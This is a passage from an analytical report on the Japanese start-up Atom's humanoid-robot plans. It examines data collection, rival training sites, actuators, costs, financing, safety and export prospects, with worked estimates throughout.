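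All members can use the data and are to contribute more recordings and advice from their own sites. News On Japan reported that they concentrate on tasks common to different workplaces. This arrangement suits companies that want to use robots but not build them. A drug maker and a mailing company do not compete for the same customers, so neither loses much if the other's robot also learns to carry a box.

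Robot makers have more reason to be careful about sharing data. Sano said at the panel that Telexistence would share basic movements such as gripping and carrying but withhold the data its business depends on. The METI official gave the example of a shipyard that could never release recordings of submarine welding but could pool ordinary welding movements with other firms. Atom could divide its data in a similar way, since it has promised to publish part of its five-fingered hand data.

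The consortium's site is smaller than planned and opened later. Yamazen (2025) announced in October 2025 that a centre with up to 50 foreign-made humanoids would open around spring 2026, and hoped to sign up ten companies by the end of 2025. By March 2026, the opening had moved to July, with about 100 resident staff planned, according to Yamazen's *Four Private Companies Establish the J-HRTI Consortium* (2026). The site opened in late August with five participating companies. A delay of a few months is modest for a new kind of facility, but the consortium planned to buy its robots, whereas Atom also has to design and build them.

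The internet company GMO uses a laboratory at its headquarters in Shibuya, Tokyo, to test humanoids on jobs such as carrying loads, and lends the robots to companies that are considering using them. The lab opened in April with ten humanoids of four types, all from Chinese manufacturers, according to Jiji Press's *GMO Opens R&D Base for Humanoid Robots* (2026). GMO hopes eventually to have 100 robots and 100 engineers. Buying finished machines let it start at once and compare designs, but a manufacturer can change or discontinue a robot, and recordings from the four types must be converted before they can be combined.

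AIRoA avoided that by using the same model of robot at all eight of its sites. Its operators work remotely from separate centres, so it can hire people far from the robots. Atom could do the same if it runs short of staff near Toyosu, provided the network delay stays low enough for handling objects.

### The scale of China's sites

Masakatsu Isobe, the head of INSOL-HIGH, told a Japanese broadcaster that there was "still virtually no gap with the rest of the world", according to News On Japan. This is hard to reconcile with what Chinese companies had already built. *AgiBot World Colosseo* reports that AgiBot had collected just over a million episodes with about 100 robots by March 2025. The company's 4,000-square-metre site reproduces homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices, and contains more than 3,000 different objects. The industrial and retail areas are full-size copies of real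 workplaces.

The paper gives a total of 2,976 hours, an average of less than 11 seconds per episode, but it also states that most episodes last 30 to 60 seconds. Either the total covers only part of the data or AgiBot counted episodes in different ways, so comparisons with Atom's hours are approximate.

AgiBot followed a cycle similar to the one Atom's president described. The team collected a small set of demonstrations for a task, trained a policy, tried it on a robot and then changed the instructions to operators. When policies paused for too long before moving, the team traced the fault to idle time in the recordings and removed it. It also kept episodes in which an operator dropped something and recovered, which made up about one per cent of the dataset, and labelled the cause of the error.

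AgiBot and J-HRTI both have about 40 square metres per robot. At that density, all 200 of Atom's planned robots would need 8,000 square metres, though some will presumably be with customers. AgiBot's robots move on wheels, which makes them easier to operate for long periods than robots that can fall over.

Local governments in China have promoted even larger sites. In October 2025, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) described a humanoid training centre in the city's Shijingshan district as the country's largest. It has 16 full-scale settings, including ones for factory work, smart homes and elderly care. The centre's size shows how much China is willing to invest, but floor space is a poor measure of how much useful data a centre collects. The announcement also comes from an authority with an interest in the centre's success.

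### More data or more human help

SB Intuitions doubts that Japanese companies should try to compete on scale. In its GENIAC plan, it calls the pursuit of 100 per cent success through enormous amounts of data a "capital game". It says this approach has reached its limits and doesn't meet factories' demand for low installation costs. Each new production line has its own parts and packaging, and few customers will pay for thousands of hours of recording before a robot starts work.

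The company therefore accepts a less reliable model and plans to manage its failures. When the model's value function predicts a failure, the robot will stop and an operator at the robotics company Qibitech will take over. In a laboratory that imitates a factory, SB Intuitions aims for the model to complete at least 80 per cent of tasks by itself and at least 95 per cent with operators' help. It will then test the system on production lines at the electronics maker Oki and the bearing maker NSK.

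For the system to reach 95 per cent, remote help has to rescue three-quarters of the model's failures. If *d* is the share of failures that the software detects in time and *r* is the share of those that the operator can put right, then

0.80 + 0.20 · *d* · *r* ≥ 0.95

so *d* · *r* must be at least 0.75. If the software detects 85 per cent of failures, the operator has to rescue 88 per cent of those.

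False alarms add to the operator's work. If the software also stopped one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded, the operator would receive 17 justified calls and 8 unnecessary ones in every 100 tasks. If each task and each call takes a minute, one operator could look after about five robots. That could be a good business, and each rescue could provide a corrective demonstration for later training. But the arrangement needs a reliable network and people on duty whenever the robots run, and the number of operators would grow with the number of robots unless the model also improved.

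SB Intuitions still plans to collect 10,000 hours of data, as many as Atom's first target. The main difference is that Atom then wants far more data and a more reliable model, whereas SB Intuitions wants each new site to need much less data. Generalist's GEN-1 needed little robot data per task after its broad training, which suggests that a large dataset can serve both aims. A smaller company can benefit only if it gets access to such a model.

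### The case for using Atom's own robot

Atom's method, teleoperation, is most useful for the parts of the job that other recordings miss. When the robot takes a heavy tray from a shelf, it has to sense the load, adjust its fingers and shift its weight at the same time. A video of a worker shows how the hands move, but a person balances differently from the robot. A hand-held gripper has no legs and usually no fingers. Teleoperating the robot itself records the load, finger movements and balance together, along with any play in the joints or delay in the motors.

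The case is weaker for picking and sorting light goods, where Atom will start. Data from hand-held devices have matched teleoperation data in tests on two arms, and people with cameras or grippers can visit many more warehouses than a humanoid can. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, describes a trend towards learning dexterous tasks mainly from human video, with robot data as "a thin alignment layer". If that continues, much of a 150,000-hour robot dataset could prove an expensive way to teach skills that a model could learn from human video.

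The plan in NEDO's summary relies on teleoperated robots and data from working sites, with no mention of egocentric video or hand-held grippers. Atom could add both without giving up the Foundry. It could have people with cameras record a wide range of shelves and boxes in customers' warehouses, and reserve its robots for heavy loads, tight fits and movements that need legs. The original video would also stay useful if Atom redesigned the robot's hand.

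## The robot, the computers and the money

Atom calls its two-legged robot with five-fingered hands the ATOM HUMANOID. According to NEDO's summary, customers should be able to install it without major changes to equipment designed for people. The robot was still in development in October. Atom's September and November statements don't give its height, weight, lifting capacity or battery life.

Battery life could be a problem. In NEDO's summaries, Muso Action, which is building a warehouse arm on a slider, puts a humanoid's power consumption at 1,500 watts and its own machine's at 400. At 1,500 watts, a robot would use 12 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour shift, and a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would last 80 minutes. Muso Action has a reason to choose a high figure for humanoids, but a two-legged robot does use power just to stand. Atom can run its robots from a cable in Toyosu, but a customer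 whose robot has to walk between shelves would need spare batteries or a charging schedule.

### What moves a joint

An actuator turns electrical power into movement at a joint. NSK, a Japanese bearing maker, and Delta Electronics, a Taiwanese power electronics maker, have exhibited a typical robot actuator. In such a unit, a motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, and a compact set of gears called a reducer converts this into slow, strong rotation. Bearings keep the rotating parts in line, and a driver controls the motor's current. NSK's data sheet gives a weight of 0.9 kilograms, a diameter of 8 centimetres and a peak torque of 110 newton-metres, enough to hold an 11-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre bar.

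If the reducer has a ratio *N*, then, ignoring losses,

torque at the joint = *N* × torque of the motor

speed of the joint = speed of the motor / *N*

With a gear ratio of 100, a motor that produces 1.1 newton-metres can deliver 110 at the joint. But the motor's inertia, its resistance to a change of speed, is multiplied at the joint by the square of the ratio, which is 10,000. If the hand bumps into a shelf, the arm therefore pushes on before the motor can give way. At a ratio of 10, the inertia is multiplied by only 100, but the motor has to be ten times as strong to deliver the same torque, which usually makes it bigger and heavier.

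Actuators with low gear ratios are called quasi-direct-drive. NSK announced one on 26 November 2026 and said it moves quickly and yields smoothly to outside forces. This could suit Atom's assembly work, because a joint that yields easily makes compliant control simpler, and compliant control helped in the Maniformer team's door test.

A humanoid needs actuators of several sizes. Holding a 5-kilogram load half a metre from the shoulder takes about 25 newton-metres, plus whatever the arm's own weight requires, so NSK's 110-newton-metre actuator would be ample. A knee needs more torque, about 135 newton-metres if the robot crouches on one leg with 55 kilograms of body and load acting 25 centimetres from the joint. NSK has also developed a small and a large version, for which its data sheet lists provisional peak torques of 30 and 210 newton-metres.

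### Why joints and hands cost so much

A humanoid with 28 body joints and between six and twenty motors in each hand has 40 to 68 motors. At an assumed price of ¥150,000 each, the 28 body actuators would cost Atom ¥4.2 million, excluding the hands, sensors, computers and batteries. Because each robot needs 28 of these actuators but only one or two of a given camera, the same cut in unit price saves much more on actuators.

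The number of motors also affects reliability. If a robot stops whenever any one of its *n* motors fails, and failures occur at random, then

average time between robot failures = average life of a motor / *n*

With 50 motors that last 20,000 hours each on average, the robot fails about every 400 hours. If Atom records short episodes, it could need about 17,500 robot hours a month to meet its 2029 data target, which would mean about 44 repairs a month. This is manageable at a data collection site with technicians and spare parts. A breakdown every few weeks would be a much bigger problem at a warehouse with two robots and no technician.

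Wear can spoil the recordings well before a part fails. A tenth of a degree of play in the shoulder shifts a hand 60 centimetres from the joint by about a millimetre, which matters when the robot has to fit parts together. Replacing the actuator removes the play but may also shift the joint's zero mark, so staff have to recalibrate the robot before recording again.

Hands are particularly difficult to build. Their motors and gears have to be small, yet the fingers take most of the knocks, and every extra kilogram in the hand adds about 6 newton-metres of torque at a shoulder 60 centimetres away. Honda, which built the humanoid ASIMO, has developed a dexterous multi-fingered hand for manufacturing but doesn't plan to commercialise it until the early 2030s, according to Japan Today's *Honda revives robotics ambitions after ASIMO*. Atom needs working five-fingered hands much sooner, though they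 don't have to meet the standards of a commercial product while its own staff are using them.

### The agreement with NSK

On the day the Foundry opened, Atom and NSK announced a memorandum of understanding on a strategic partnership. Atom confirmed the memorandum in its September statement but did not specify any parts, quantities, test programme or delivery dates. NSK works on actuators, so the partnership most likely concerns the robot's joints. A memorandum usually records an intention to work together, so it is weaker evidence of parts supply than an order would be.

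NSK is aiming to launch its humanoid robot actuators in 2028, according to DIGITIMES's *NSK develops humanoid robot actuators, targets 2028 launch*, but Atom wants to deliver 200 robots in 2027. Atom could use pre-production units, or buy actuators elsewhere and switch later. Switching would change the weight, delay and play of the joints, and engineers would have to check whether a model trained on the old joints still worked on the new ones.

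NSK has other partners too. In May, it signed a memorandum with Delta on robotics and set up a department to commercialise its robot business (NSK, 2026). It had already bought more than a third of the voting rights in RT Corporation, a Tokyo developer of humanoids and other robots that work alongside people (NSK, *Strategic Investment in AI Robotic Company, RT Corporation*, 2025). Under Japanese company law, that is enough to block major decisions such as a merger. NSK will also let SB Intuitions test robots on one of its production lines. It makes sense for a parts maker to supply several robot companies, and Atom would benefit if their combined orders brought prices down, but Atom can't count on priority when parts are scarce.

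Some competitors have firmer arrangements. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported in May that the British company Humanoid has a binding agreement with the German parts maker Schaeffler. Humanoid will buy actuators from Schaeffler, whose factories are to take at least 1,000 of Humanoid's wheeled robots by 2032. Schaeffler therefore has a reason to make the actuators reliable, since it will use the robots itself. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January that Hyundai Mobis will supply the actuators for Atlas. Both companies belong to Hyundai Motor Group, which aims to make tens of thousands of robots and put them to work within a few years. A supplier that expects such large orders from its own group can invest in a production line with much less risk than one waiting for a start-up's first large order.

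### Who gets the first robots

A heading in Yokoyama's August article refers to starting production of 100 robots at around ¥12 million each, or about ¥1.2 billion in total. It is unclear from the heading whether ¥12 million is the cost of building a robot or the price a customer would pay. If it is the cost, Atom has to find the ¥1.2 billion before it earns anything from the robots. If it is the price, Atom could take in at most about ¥1.2 billion from them, and building them could cost more.

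Atom's GENIAC plan fits the first reading better. According to NEDO's summary, the robots Atom builds during the project will be used for data collection and trials at working sites. Sales are to start in fiscal 2030, which begins in April of that year, along with fees for using the model, charges for trials and installation support, and access to the data platform. Under that plan, the first 100 robots are for Atom's own development, and some will work at other companies' sites.

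Atom's November statement has a faster schedule than its GENIAC plan, with 200 deliveries in 2027 and 10,000 in 2030. The GENIAC plan has a total of only 30 robots by August 2027 and 200 by September 2029. Atom may have sped up its schedule, or the GENIAC figures may cover only the robots in the subsidised project. In the November statement, Atom mentions delivering robots and installing them at customers' sites, but does not name the customers or say whether they will buy, rent or borrow the robots. If Atom sells robots in 2027, it will be more than two years ahead of the start date for sales in its GENIAC plan.

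The target for 2030, 10,000 robots a year, is far more ambitious. Atom would have to raise its annual deliveries fiftyfold in three years, to 40 robots each working day. At 50 motors per robot, it would need half a million motors a year. Schaeffler's order, which Robotics & Automation News described as one of the largest disclosed for humanoids, is for a four-digit number of robots over several years. KDDI, a far larger company than Atom, plans to bring 1,000 robots to market in 2030 and 10,000 in 2035, according to NEDO's summaries.

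Atom says it will work with parts makers and manufacturing partners on design, purchasing, assembly and inspection, so it may not do all the assembly itself. It also says it will increase output in stages as it checks safety and quality at customers' sites.

Larger volumes should make each robot cheaper. Manufacturers often find that unit cost falls by a roughly constant share with each doubling of output. Going from 200 robots a year to 10,000 takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling cut costs by 15 per cent, a ¥12 million robot would then cost about ¥4.8 million. The 15 per cent rate is an assumption, and a company that keeps redesigning its hands and joints would save less, because it would have to relearn some of the production process with each new design.

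### Why Atom wants its own computers

Atom plans to build its own on-site cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI training. According to the November statement, Atom expects the cluster to help it develop and test its models faster. The statement does not give the cluster's size or price.

A rough calculation shows how many GPUs might be useful. Training a model takes about 6 × *P* × *D* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the small units of images and text that the model processes. Suppose Atom trains a model with 5 billion parameters, the same number as π0.7, and takes one example of 1,000 tokens from every second of recording. Then 10,000 hours of data contain 36 billion tokens, and one pass through them takes about 10²¹ operations. A modern GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second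 would need about a month. With 150,000 hours of data, it would need 15 months, but 64 GPUs working together would take a little over a week.

A useful cluster can therefore be small by the standards of language-model developers. Atom would still need more computing than calculated here, because engineers usually make several passes through the data, try many versions of a model and discard most of them. A world model that predicts video could take much more computing than the VLA.

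Renting GPUs would avoid the initial expense. Buying becomes cheaper after *H* hours of use, where

*H* = purchase price / (hourly rent − hourly running cost)

Suppose a GPU and its share of the server cost ¥6 million, renting one costs ¥450 an hour, and power and maintenance cost ¥100 an hour. The break-even time *H* is then about 17,000 hours, which is roughly two years of constant use or four years at half use. After four years, newer chips may have made the purchase look like a bad one. These prices are only examples, but they show that a cluster has to be used heavily to pay for itself. Atom's repeated cycle of recording, training and testing could keep it in use.

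Owning the computers also has practical advantages. Engineers can start a training run as soon as new recordings arrive, and customers' factory videos can stay on Atom's premises. It also avoids slow data transfers. At 300 GB an hour before compression, 150,000 hours of video amount to 45 million GB, and sending even a fiftieth of that over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about eight days.

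In September Atom said it would obtain large-scale computing through the GENIAC project as well as using the cluster, but it didn't explain in either statement whether the subsidy can pay for its own machines. MW, the house builder in the same programme, plans to combine its own cluster with Amazon's cloud service and retrain its model every month. With such a mix, a company can own enough GPUs for everyday work and rent more for the largest training runs.

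### Shares, loans and a subsidy

Atom raised its first large sum from investors in a ¥3 billion seed round (a start-up's first major sale of shares), which it announced on 27 May 2026. Digital Today reported that the venture-capital firms ANRI, Beyond Next Ventures and JAFCO led the round. The other investors included the government-backed JIC Venture Growth Investments. The money was for hiring AI engineers, developing the robot and its world model, building a supply chain and setting up data-collection centres. Atom doesn't have to repay it, but the investors now own part of the company.

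Yokoyama's October profile gives Atom's capital, including capital reserves, as ¥1.53 billion, about half of what it raised. Accounting may explain the difference, so it doesn't show that the rest is missing or spent. Japanese companies record at least half of the money paid for new shares as capital and can put the remainder into capital reserves. Many then reduce their official capital for tax reasons and move the difference to another account. Atom's official capital was ¥10 million in August. If Atom did this, a round of slightly over ¥3 billion would leave about ¥1.53 billion in capital and capital reserves.

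Atom signed a ¥1.5 billion loan agreement with Mizuho Bank on 4 August and won the GENIAC award in September. Atom noted that an earlier GENIAC call for robot projects, which closed in March, had excluded multi-purpose machines such as humanoids, so its award came from the first call open to humanoid developers.

The award is a subsidy, but neither Atom's statement nor NEDO's summary gives an amount, a rate or a ceiling. Subsidies of this kind normally cover only a share of approved costs, and the funder often pays after the company has spent the money. If the rate were two-thirds and Atom spent ¥3 billion, it would pay ¥1 billion itself and might have to cover the other ¥2 billion until the subsidy arrived.

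Bank credit can bridge such a gap. On 24 November, Atom announced credit lines totalling ¥4.5 billion from Japan's three largest banks. A credit line lets a company borrow up to a limit under agreed conditions. Atom pointed out that the ¥4.5 billion was this limit, not money it had received, and did not say how much it had drawn.

| Announced or signed in 2026 | Source | Amount | Type of finance |
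|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | ANRI, Beyond Next Ventures, JAFCO and others | ¥3 billion | Shares |
| 4 August | Mizuho Bank | ¥1.5 billion | Loan agreement, replaced in November |
| 9 September | GENIAC | Not stated | Subsidy |
| 24 November | Mizuho Bank | ¥1.5 billion | Credit line |
| 24 November | Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation | ¥2 billion | Credit line |
| 24 November | MUFG Bank | ¥1 billion | Credit line |

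The table lists the same ¥1.5 billion from Mizuho twice. According to a note in the November statement, Atom and the bank revised the terms of the August loan and replaced it with the new agreement. The November announcement therefore added ¥3 billion of borrowing capacity. Shares and credit together total at most ¥7.5 billion, excluding the subsidy and before subtracting what Atom has already spent.

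The banks' willingness to lend is a good sign for Atom, but not an independent one, because all three have affiliates that invested in the seed round. If the robots sell badly, the shareholders lose their investment, but the banks can still demand repayment. If Atom borrowed the full ¥4.5 billion at an assumed interest rate of 2 per cent, it would owe ¥90 million a year in interest. Under the GENIAC plan, sales don't begin until 2030, so until then Atom would have to pay the interest from its existing money, new investment or any early income.

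Collecting the data alone could use up most of the ¥7.5 billion. At *DemoFoundry*'s hourly rate for teleoperation, and ¥150 to the dollar, 150,000 hours would cost about ¥6.5 billion. Building 200 robots at ¥12 million each would add ¥2.4 billion, for a total of ¥8.9 billion before GPUs and engineers' salaries. The two sums may overlap a little, since the hourly rate could include some of the cost of the robots, and Japanese operators may be cheaper. Even with the subsidy, Atom will probably have to raise more money before it finishes the GENIAC project, and certainly before it builds 10,000 robots a year, which at ¥4.8 million each would cost ¥48 billion annually.

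Aoki told Yokoyama that he had first wanted ¥5 billion and that seeing the business through would take ¥100 billion to ¥200 billion, which he thinks Japan could earn back through exports. The shares and credit lines cover 4 to 8 per cent of what he says the business needs. If Atom reaches its targets for data, robots and success rates by August 2027, investors in the next round will be able to judge it by its results as well as its plans.

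## Can humanoid robots become a core Japanese industry?

Atom's argument for a national humanoid industry has four steps. Japan is short of workers, particularly in factories and warehouses. Those workplaces are designed for human bodies, so humanoid robots can work there without a rebuild. Japan's parts makers are strong enough to supply such robots. And if the robots, data and models are Japanese, the country depends less on foreign companies. In NEDO's published summary, Atom adds that an inflow of foreign humanoids would raise economic and national security concerns.

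Even if all of this is true, Japan may not develop a humanoid industry. A shortage of workers creates demand for any machine that can do the job, including imports and machines that aren't humanoid, and a Japanese gear maker can sell to Atom's competitors.

### Where workers are short

Japan's population aged 15 to 64 fell from a peak of about 87 million in 1995 to below 74 million by 2024, according to the government's Statistics Bureau. A record 67.8 million people still had jobs in 2024 because more women and older people were working, but employers can't count on finding many more workers, and some jobs attract few young people. In construction, more than a third of workers are 55 or older and only about a tenth are under 30, as Data World (2026) reported in *Physical AI: Japan Can Win with the "Brain"*. In warehouses, picking goods and loading sorting machines make up about half the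 work, and people still do most of it by hand, according to Muso Action's GENIAC plan.

These industries also stand to lose skill. Data World cites a survey in which more than half of manufacturers said they must pass on the knack of adjusting to circumstances. Tomoyuki Izu, who runs the robot developer Attraclab, wants AI to learn from craftsmen's movements and from what they say as they work, such as "ease off a little here". Atom's recordings of force might capture part of this knack. But Atom's first jobs, picking and sorting, require less of it, so Atom would relieve a shortage of workers well before a shortage of expertise.

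### Legs or wheels

As head of model research at Toyota Research Institute, Russ Tedrake said that a main attraction of humanoids was their ability to do a huge variety of tasks in existing environments. In July 2026 his new company, Walden Robotics, came out of secrecy with $300 million and robots that have a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. Asked why the robots had no legs, Tedrake said of people on the factory floor, "they aren't ready, and they don't want them yet", as Popa (2026) reported in *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and no legs*.

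The two positions are compatible, since a robot with human-like arms on a wheeled base can use most shelves and benches. According to The Rundown Robotics, one Walden robot already works eight-hour shifts at a Toyota plant, where it loads and unloads car parts, cleans machinery and does kitting. Atom wants its robot to do kitting too. A single robot is a small sample, but Atom has not yet reported a comparable deployment.

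Toyota plans to install 400,000 robots between 2028 and 2040. In *How Will Toyota Deploy 400,000 ELEY Robots?*, the consultant Imaizumi (2026) cites the carmaker's November results, which allocate 150,000 to Toyota and its group companies and 250,000 to suppliers. *Toyota Plans to Use 400,000 Robots in Its Factories* (The Village Ukraine, 2026) reports that the total covers other types of robot as well as humanoids, and includes replacements for existing equipment. Li's *Toyota Plans to Deploy 400,000 Robots in Its Manufacturing Operations* describes all of the robots as developed by Toyota, but Imaizumi's total includes purchased machines. If Imaizumi is right, Atom could sell to Toyota's suppliers.

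It would then have to compete with Toyota's own robot, ELEY. Toyota, the country's largest manufacturer, looked at much the same factory work as Atom but chose wheels instead of legs. It also chose two-fingered hands because five-fingered ones break more easily. According to Imaizumi, ELEY weighs about 50 kilograms, takes up 48 by 45 centimetres of floor and uses no power to stand still. Li reports that ELEY learned to fold T-shirts almost perfectly after two weeks and about 1,500 practice runs.

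The case for legs rests partly on a long trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its two-legged Figure 02 had worked there for 11 months, in ten-hour weekday shifts. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. Figure named the forearm, which a wheeled robot would also need, as a leading point of failure. The trial is good evidence that a legged robot can last for months on a production line, but weaker evidence that the job needed legs, since the robots took about 1.2 million steps on a factory floor, only about 13 per part.

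Boston Dynamics is preparing to make robots in much larger numbers. The production version of Atlas can lift 50 kilograms, reach 2.3 metres and change its own batteries. By January, the company had committed all of its 2026 robots to Hyundai, its majority shareholder, and Google DeepMind, its research partner, so the orders are little evidence of demand from independent customers.

Walking is improving quickly. The winning robot in Beijing's humanoid half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes in 2025 and just over 50 minutes in April 2026, according to Data World. The faster time suggests that the legs are no longer the slowest part of the robot to develop, although running along a road is a different skill from setting down a heavy tray next to a colleague.

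Legs are most useful where there are stairs, rubble or high thresholds, such as on building sites, in shipyards and in disaster areas. Atom plans to start in logistics, which has few of these obstacles. KDDI's GENIAC plan lists two-legged robots, arms hung from above and arms on wheels among the machines the company may bring to market.

### What happens when a robot falls

Manufacturing safety standards are less mature for walking robots than for wheeled ones, according to i-SCOOP. The difference is due to the emergency stop, because a wheeled robot with a heavy base stays in place when a worker cuts its power, while a two-legged robot falls over.

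If a robot of height *L* tips over like a rigid pole, the top of its head hits the floor at

*v* = √(3*gL*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot 1.6 metres tall, that comes to 6.9 metres per second, or about 25 kilometres an hour. It could fall in any direction, so nobody could safely stand within 1.6 metres of it, and this circle covers about 8 square metres. Few warehouse aisles have that much room to spare.

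The robot could crouch or kneel before its power goes off. But for that second or so, people's safety would depend on the motors and software, and a worker may be pressing the button because those have failed. An international committee has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. Until such rules are settled, a customer can put the robot behind a fence or run it when nobody is around. Either way the robot can use ordinary shelves, but the customer loses much of the benefit of a robot that can work among people. Boston Dynamics says that Atlas can detect people and work without a fence, though a customer's insurer and safety officer would still have to agree.

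The Japanese government's *AI Robotics Strategy* (2026), which ministries adopted in March and revised in May, lists safety certification and the division of liability among the obstacles common to many industries. It also calls for safer, more stable walking.

### What an hour of robot work costs

The slowness and sudden failures of current VLAs, which SB Intuitions hopes to cure, also make a robot's work more expensive. A slow robot can still be worth buying if it works long hours and rarely needs help. The cost of getting as much done as a person does in one hour is

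*C* = (*K* / *H* + *w* / *n*) / *s*

where *K* is the robot's annual cost, *H* its working hours in a year, *w* the hourly cost of a human minder, *n* the number of robots each minder looks after, and *s* the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's.

Suppose a robot costs ¥12 million, lasts five years and needs repairs costing a tenth of its price each year. Then *K* is ¥3.6 million. Suppose also that the robot works two shifts a day, or 4,000 hours a year, at half a person's speed, and that a worker costs ¥2,000 an hour. In the earlier example, one person could look after about three robots at a 90 per cent success rate, or about 25 at 99 per cent.

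| Price of the robot | Cost at 90% success | Cost at 99% success | Human worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥12 million | ¥3,130 | ¥1,960 | ¥2,000 |
| ¥4.8 million | ¥2,050 | ¥880 | ¥2,000 |

On these rough prices and wages, raising the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent saves slightly more than cutting the robot's price by 60 per cent. If the ¥12 million robot works only one shift, its cost at 99 per cent success rises to ¥3,760, so Atom needs customers that operate in the evening or at night. Atom's benchmark target is 90 per cent, which would not be enough if the robot did no better in a customer's warehouse.

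Repairs could cost more than this. In September the internet company GMO introduced a van that takes an engineer to broken-down humanoids, as Ghoshal (2026) described in *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*. The service should shorten stoppages, but it also suggests that owners can't yet expect humanoids to run for long without expert help.

Most customers are still buying only a few robots. The American start-up Robot.com, which sells a wheeled humanoid for kitchens and warehouses, had fewer than 40 at work across a dozen customers, according to The Next Web's *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*. An average of about three per customer is enough to test the robot but not to replace a shift of workers.

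### Strong parts makers and Chinese competitors

Japan is already strong in robot components. Companies such as Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco have long supplied precision reducers to robot makers around the world, and the government's strategy lists the supply chain for parts, materials and equipment among the country's main assets. Atom benefits from having such suppliers nearby, because its engineers can visit a factory, test a sample and ask for changes within days. But the suppliers can also sell to Atom's foreign competitors, so Japan could end up with a large humanoid parts business while making hardly any of the robots itself.

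China has factories, customers and government support at home. Jin, an economist at Fujitsu, argues in *China's Accelerating Humanoid Robot Strategy* (2026) that policy and a huge domestic market have driven the growth of China's robot industry. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country. Jin's definition of a humanoid includes robots with wheels instead of legs, so counts of humanoids may include more machines than Atom's description suggests.

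The market researcher Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, while its rival IDC put the total at nearly 18,000. Most were Chinese. Omdia credited AgiBot with more than 5,000, which is 25 times what Atom hopes to deliver in 2027. If each doubling of output cuts costs by 15 per cent, as in the earlier example, AgiBot's higher volume would make its unit cost less than half of Atom's, even with identical designs and wages.

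Chinese prices are already low. Unitree launched its G1 in 2024 at about $16,000, or ¥2.4 million at ¥150 to the dollar, a fifth of the ¥12 million that Yokoyama reported for Atom's robot. The G1 is small, however, and the basic version lacks five-fingered hands, so it couldn't do most of the work Atom has in mind. But selling thousands of small humanoids to laboratories and schools would give Unitree experience with motors, batteries and assembly that it could use to build a stronger model for factories.

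Atom's best answer is to avoid competing on price alone. A factory that loses an hour of production whenever a robot stops may pay more for quick repairs, a reliable arm and engineers who speak Japanese. Some customers will also refuse Chinese machines on security grounds. In 2025, researchers at the security company Alias Robotics found that a Unitree G1 was sending data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. These advantages are strongest in Japan. A buyer in Indonesia or Brazil has no particular reason to prefer a Japanese robot unless it works better than a Chinese one.

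Atom also has rivals in Japan. In an article on the start-up Highlanders, Imaizumi reported that the company and Mitsubishi Motors plan to produce about 1,000 humanoids a month. That would be about 12,000 a year, more than Atom's goal for 2030, and Mitsubishi already has experience manufacturing cars. The competition is good for Japan, because a core industry needs more than one maker, but Atom would have to share the available engineers, parts and subsidies.

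### What a ¥5 trillion surplus would take

Aoki bases his hope that exports would repay the investment on a possible annual trade surplus of ¥5 trillion, a figure he gave Yokoyama. The published part of the interview includes no date or calculation for it. A surplus that size would be large enough for a core industry. According to the finance ministry's trade statistics, Japan exported goods worth about ¥107 trillion in 2024, including nearly ¥18 trillion of cars, and ran a trade deficit of ¥5.3 trillion, which the robot surplus would have almost eliminated.

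The number of robots Japan would have to export each year is

*N* = *S* / (*p* · (1 − *m*))

where *S* is the surplus, *p* the price of a robot and *m* the share of that price that goes on imported parts and materials. At ¥12 million each, and with no imports at all, *N* is about 417,000. If imports take 30 per cent of the price, it rises to 595,000. If mass production also brings the price down to ¥4.8 million, it reaches nearly 1.5 million.

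Even 417,000 humanoids a year is 23 to 32 times the estimates of world shipments in 2025. It is more than the total number of robots, of all types, that Toyota plans to install over 13 years. Hyundai's planned American robot factory would make 30,000 a year, according to Boston Dynamics, so Japan would need 14 factories of that size. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, after more than half a century of development.

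Atom aims to deliver 10,000 robots in 2030. At ¥12 million each, they would bring in ¥120 billion, or 2.4 per cent of the ¥5 trillion, even if all of them were exported and contained no imported parts. If output then doubled every year, it would pass 417,000 robots in 2036. Chinese makers have recently grown that fast, but from a few hundred or a few thousand robots. Doubling from 200,000 to 400,000 in a year would require far more factories, parts and customers.

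Robot sales needn't provide the entire surplus, because Atom also plans to charge for the use of its model. If foreign owners paid ¥1 million a year per robot for software and support, 2 million robots would bring in ¥2 trillion a year. If Japanese companies would otherwise buy 100,000 foreign humanoids a year at ¥12 million each, making those robots in Japan would reduce annual imports by up to ¥1.2 trillion. Both routes make Aoki's figure less extreme, but they still require a market many times its present size and a large Japanese share of it.

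Atom's aim of raising Japan's GDP by 1 per cent involves a similar amount, just over ¥6 trillion, as Japan's GDP is somewhat over ¥600 trillion. GDP counts the value a country adds, so the cost of imported parts has to be subtracted here as well. If the growth is to come from exports, a further difficulty is that the new robot factories would need workers. Japan is short of workers, so many would come from other companies, whose output would then fall.

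Robots working in Japan could raise GDP without that problem, by filling jobs that nobody takes. Japan's 67.8 million workers produce ¥600 trillion a year, or about ¥9 million each. A robot that works two shifts at half a person's speed does one person's work, so it would take almost 700,000 such robots to add 1 per cent to GDP, and more if they do jobs of below-average value. If Atom delivers 10,000 robots a year to Japanese customers and each lasts five years, 50,000 will be at work at any time, which would add at most 0.07 per cent.

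### What the government supports

The *AI Robotics Strategy* also aims to build a new core industry, but one that covers AI-controlled robots of all kinds. It forecasts that the world market will reach ¥60 trillion in 2040 and sets a target of ¥20 trillion for Japan, as a third force alongside the United States and China. It aims to have about 10 million AI robots installed in Japan by then. That would take more than 700,000 installations a year starting in 2027, whereas Japanese customers installed about 45,000 industrial robots in 2024. The installation target is easier to believe if it includes cheap cleaning and delivery machines.

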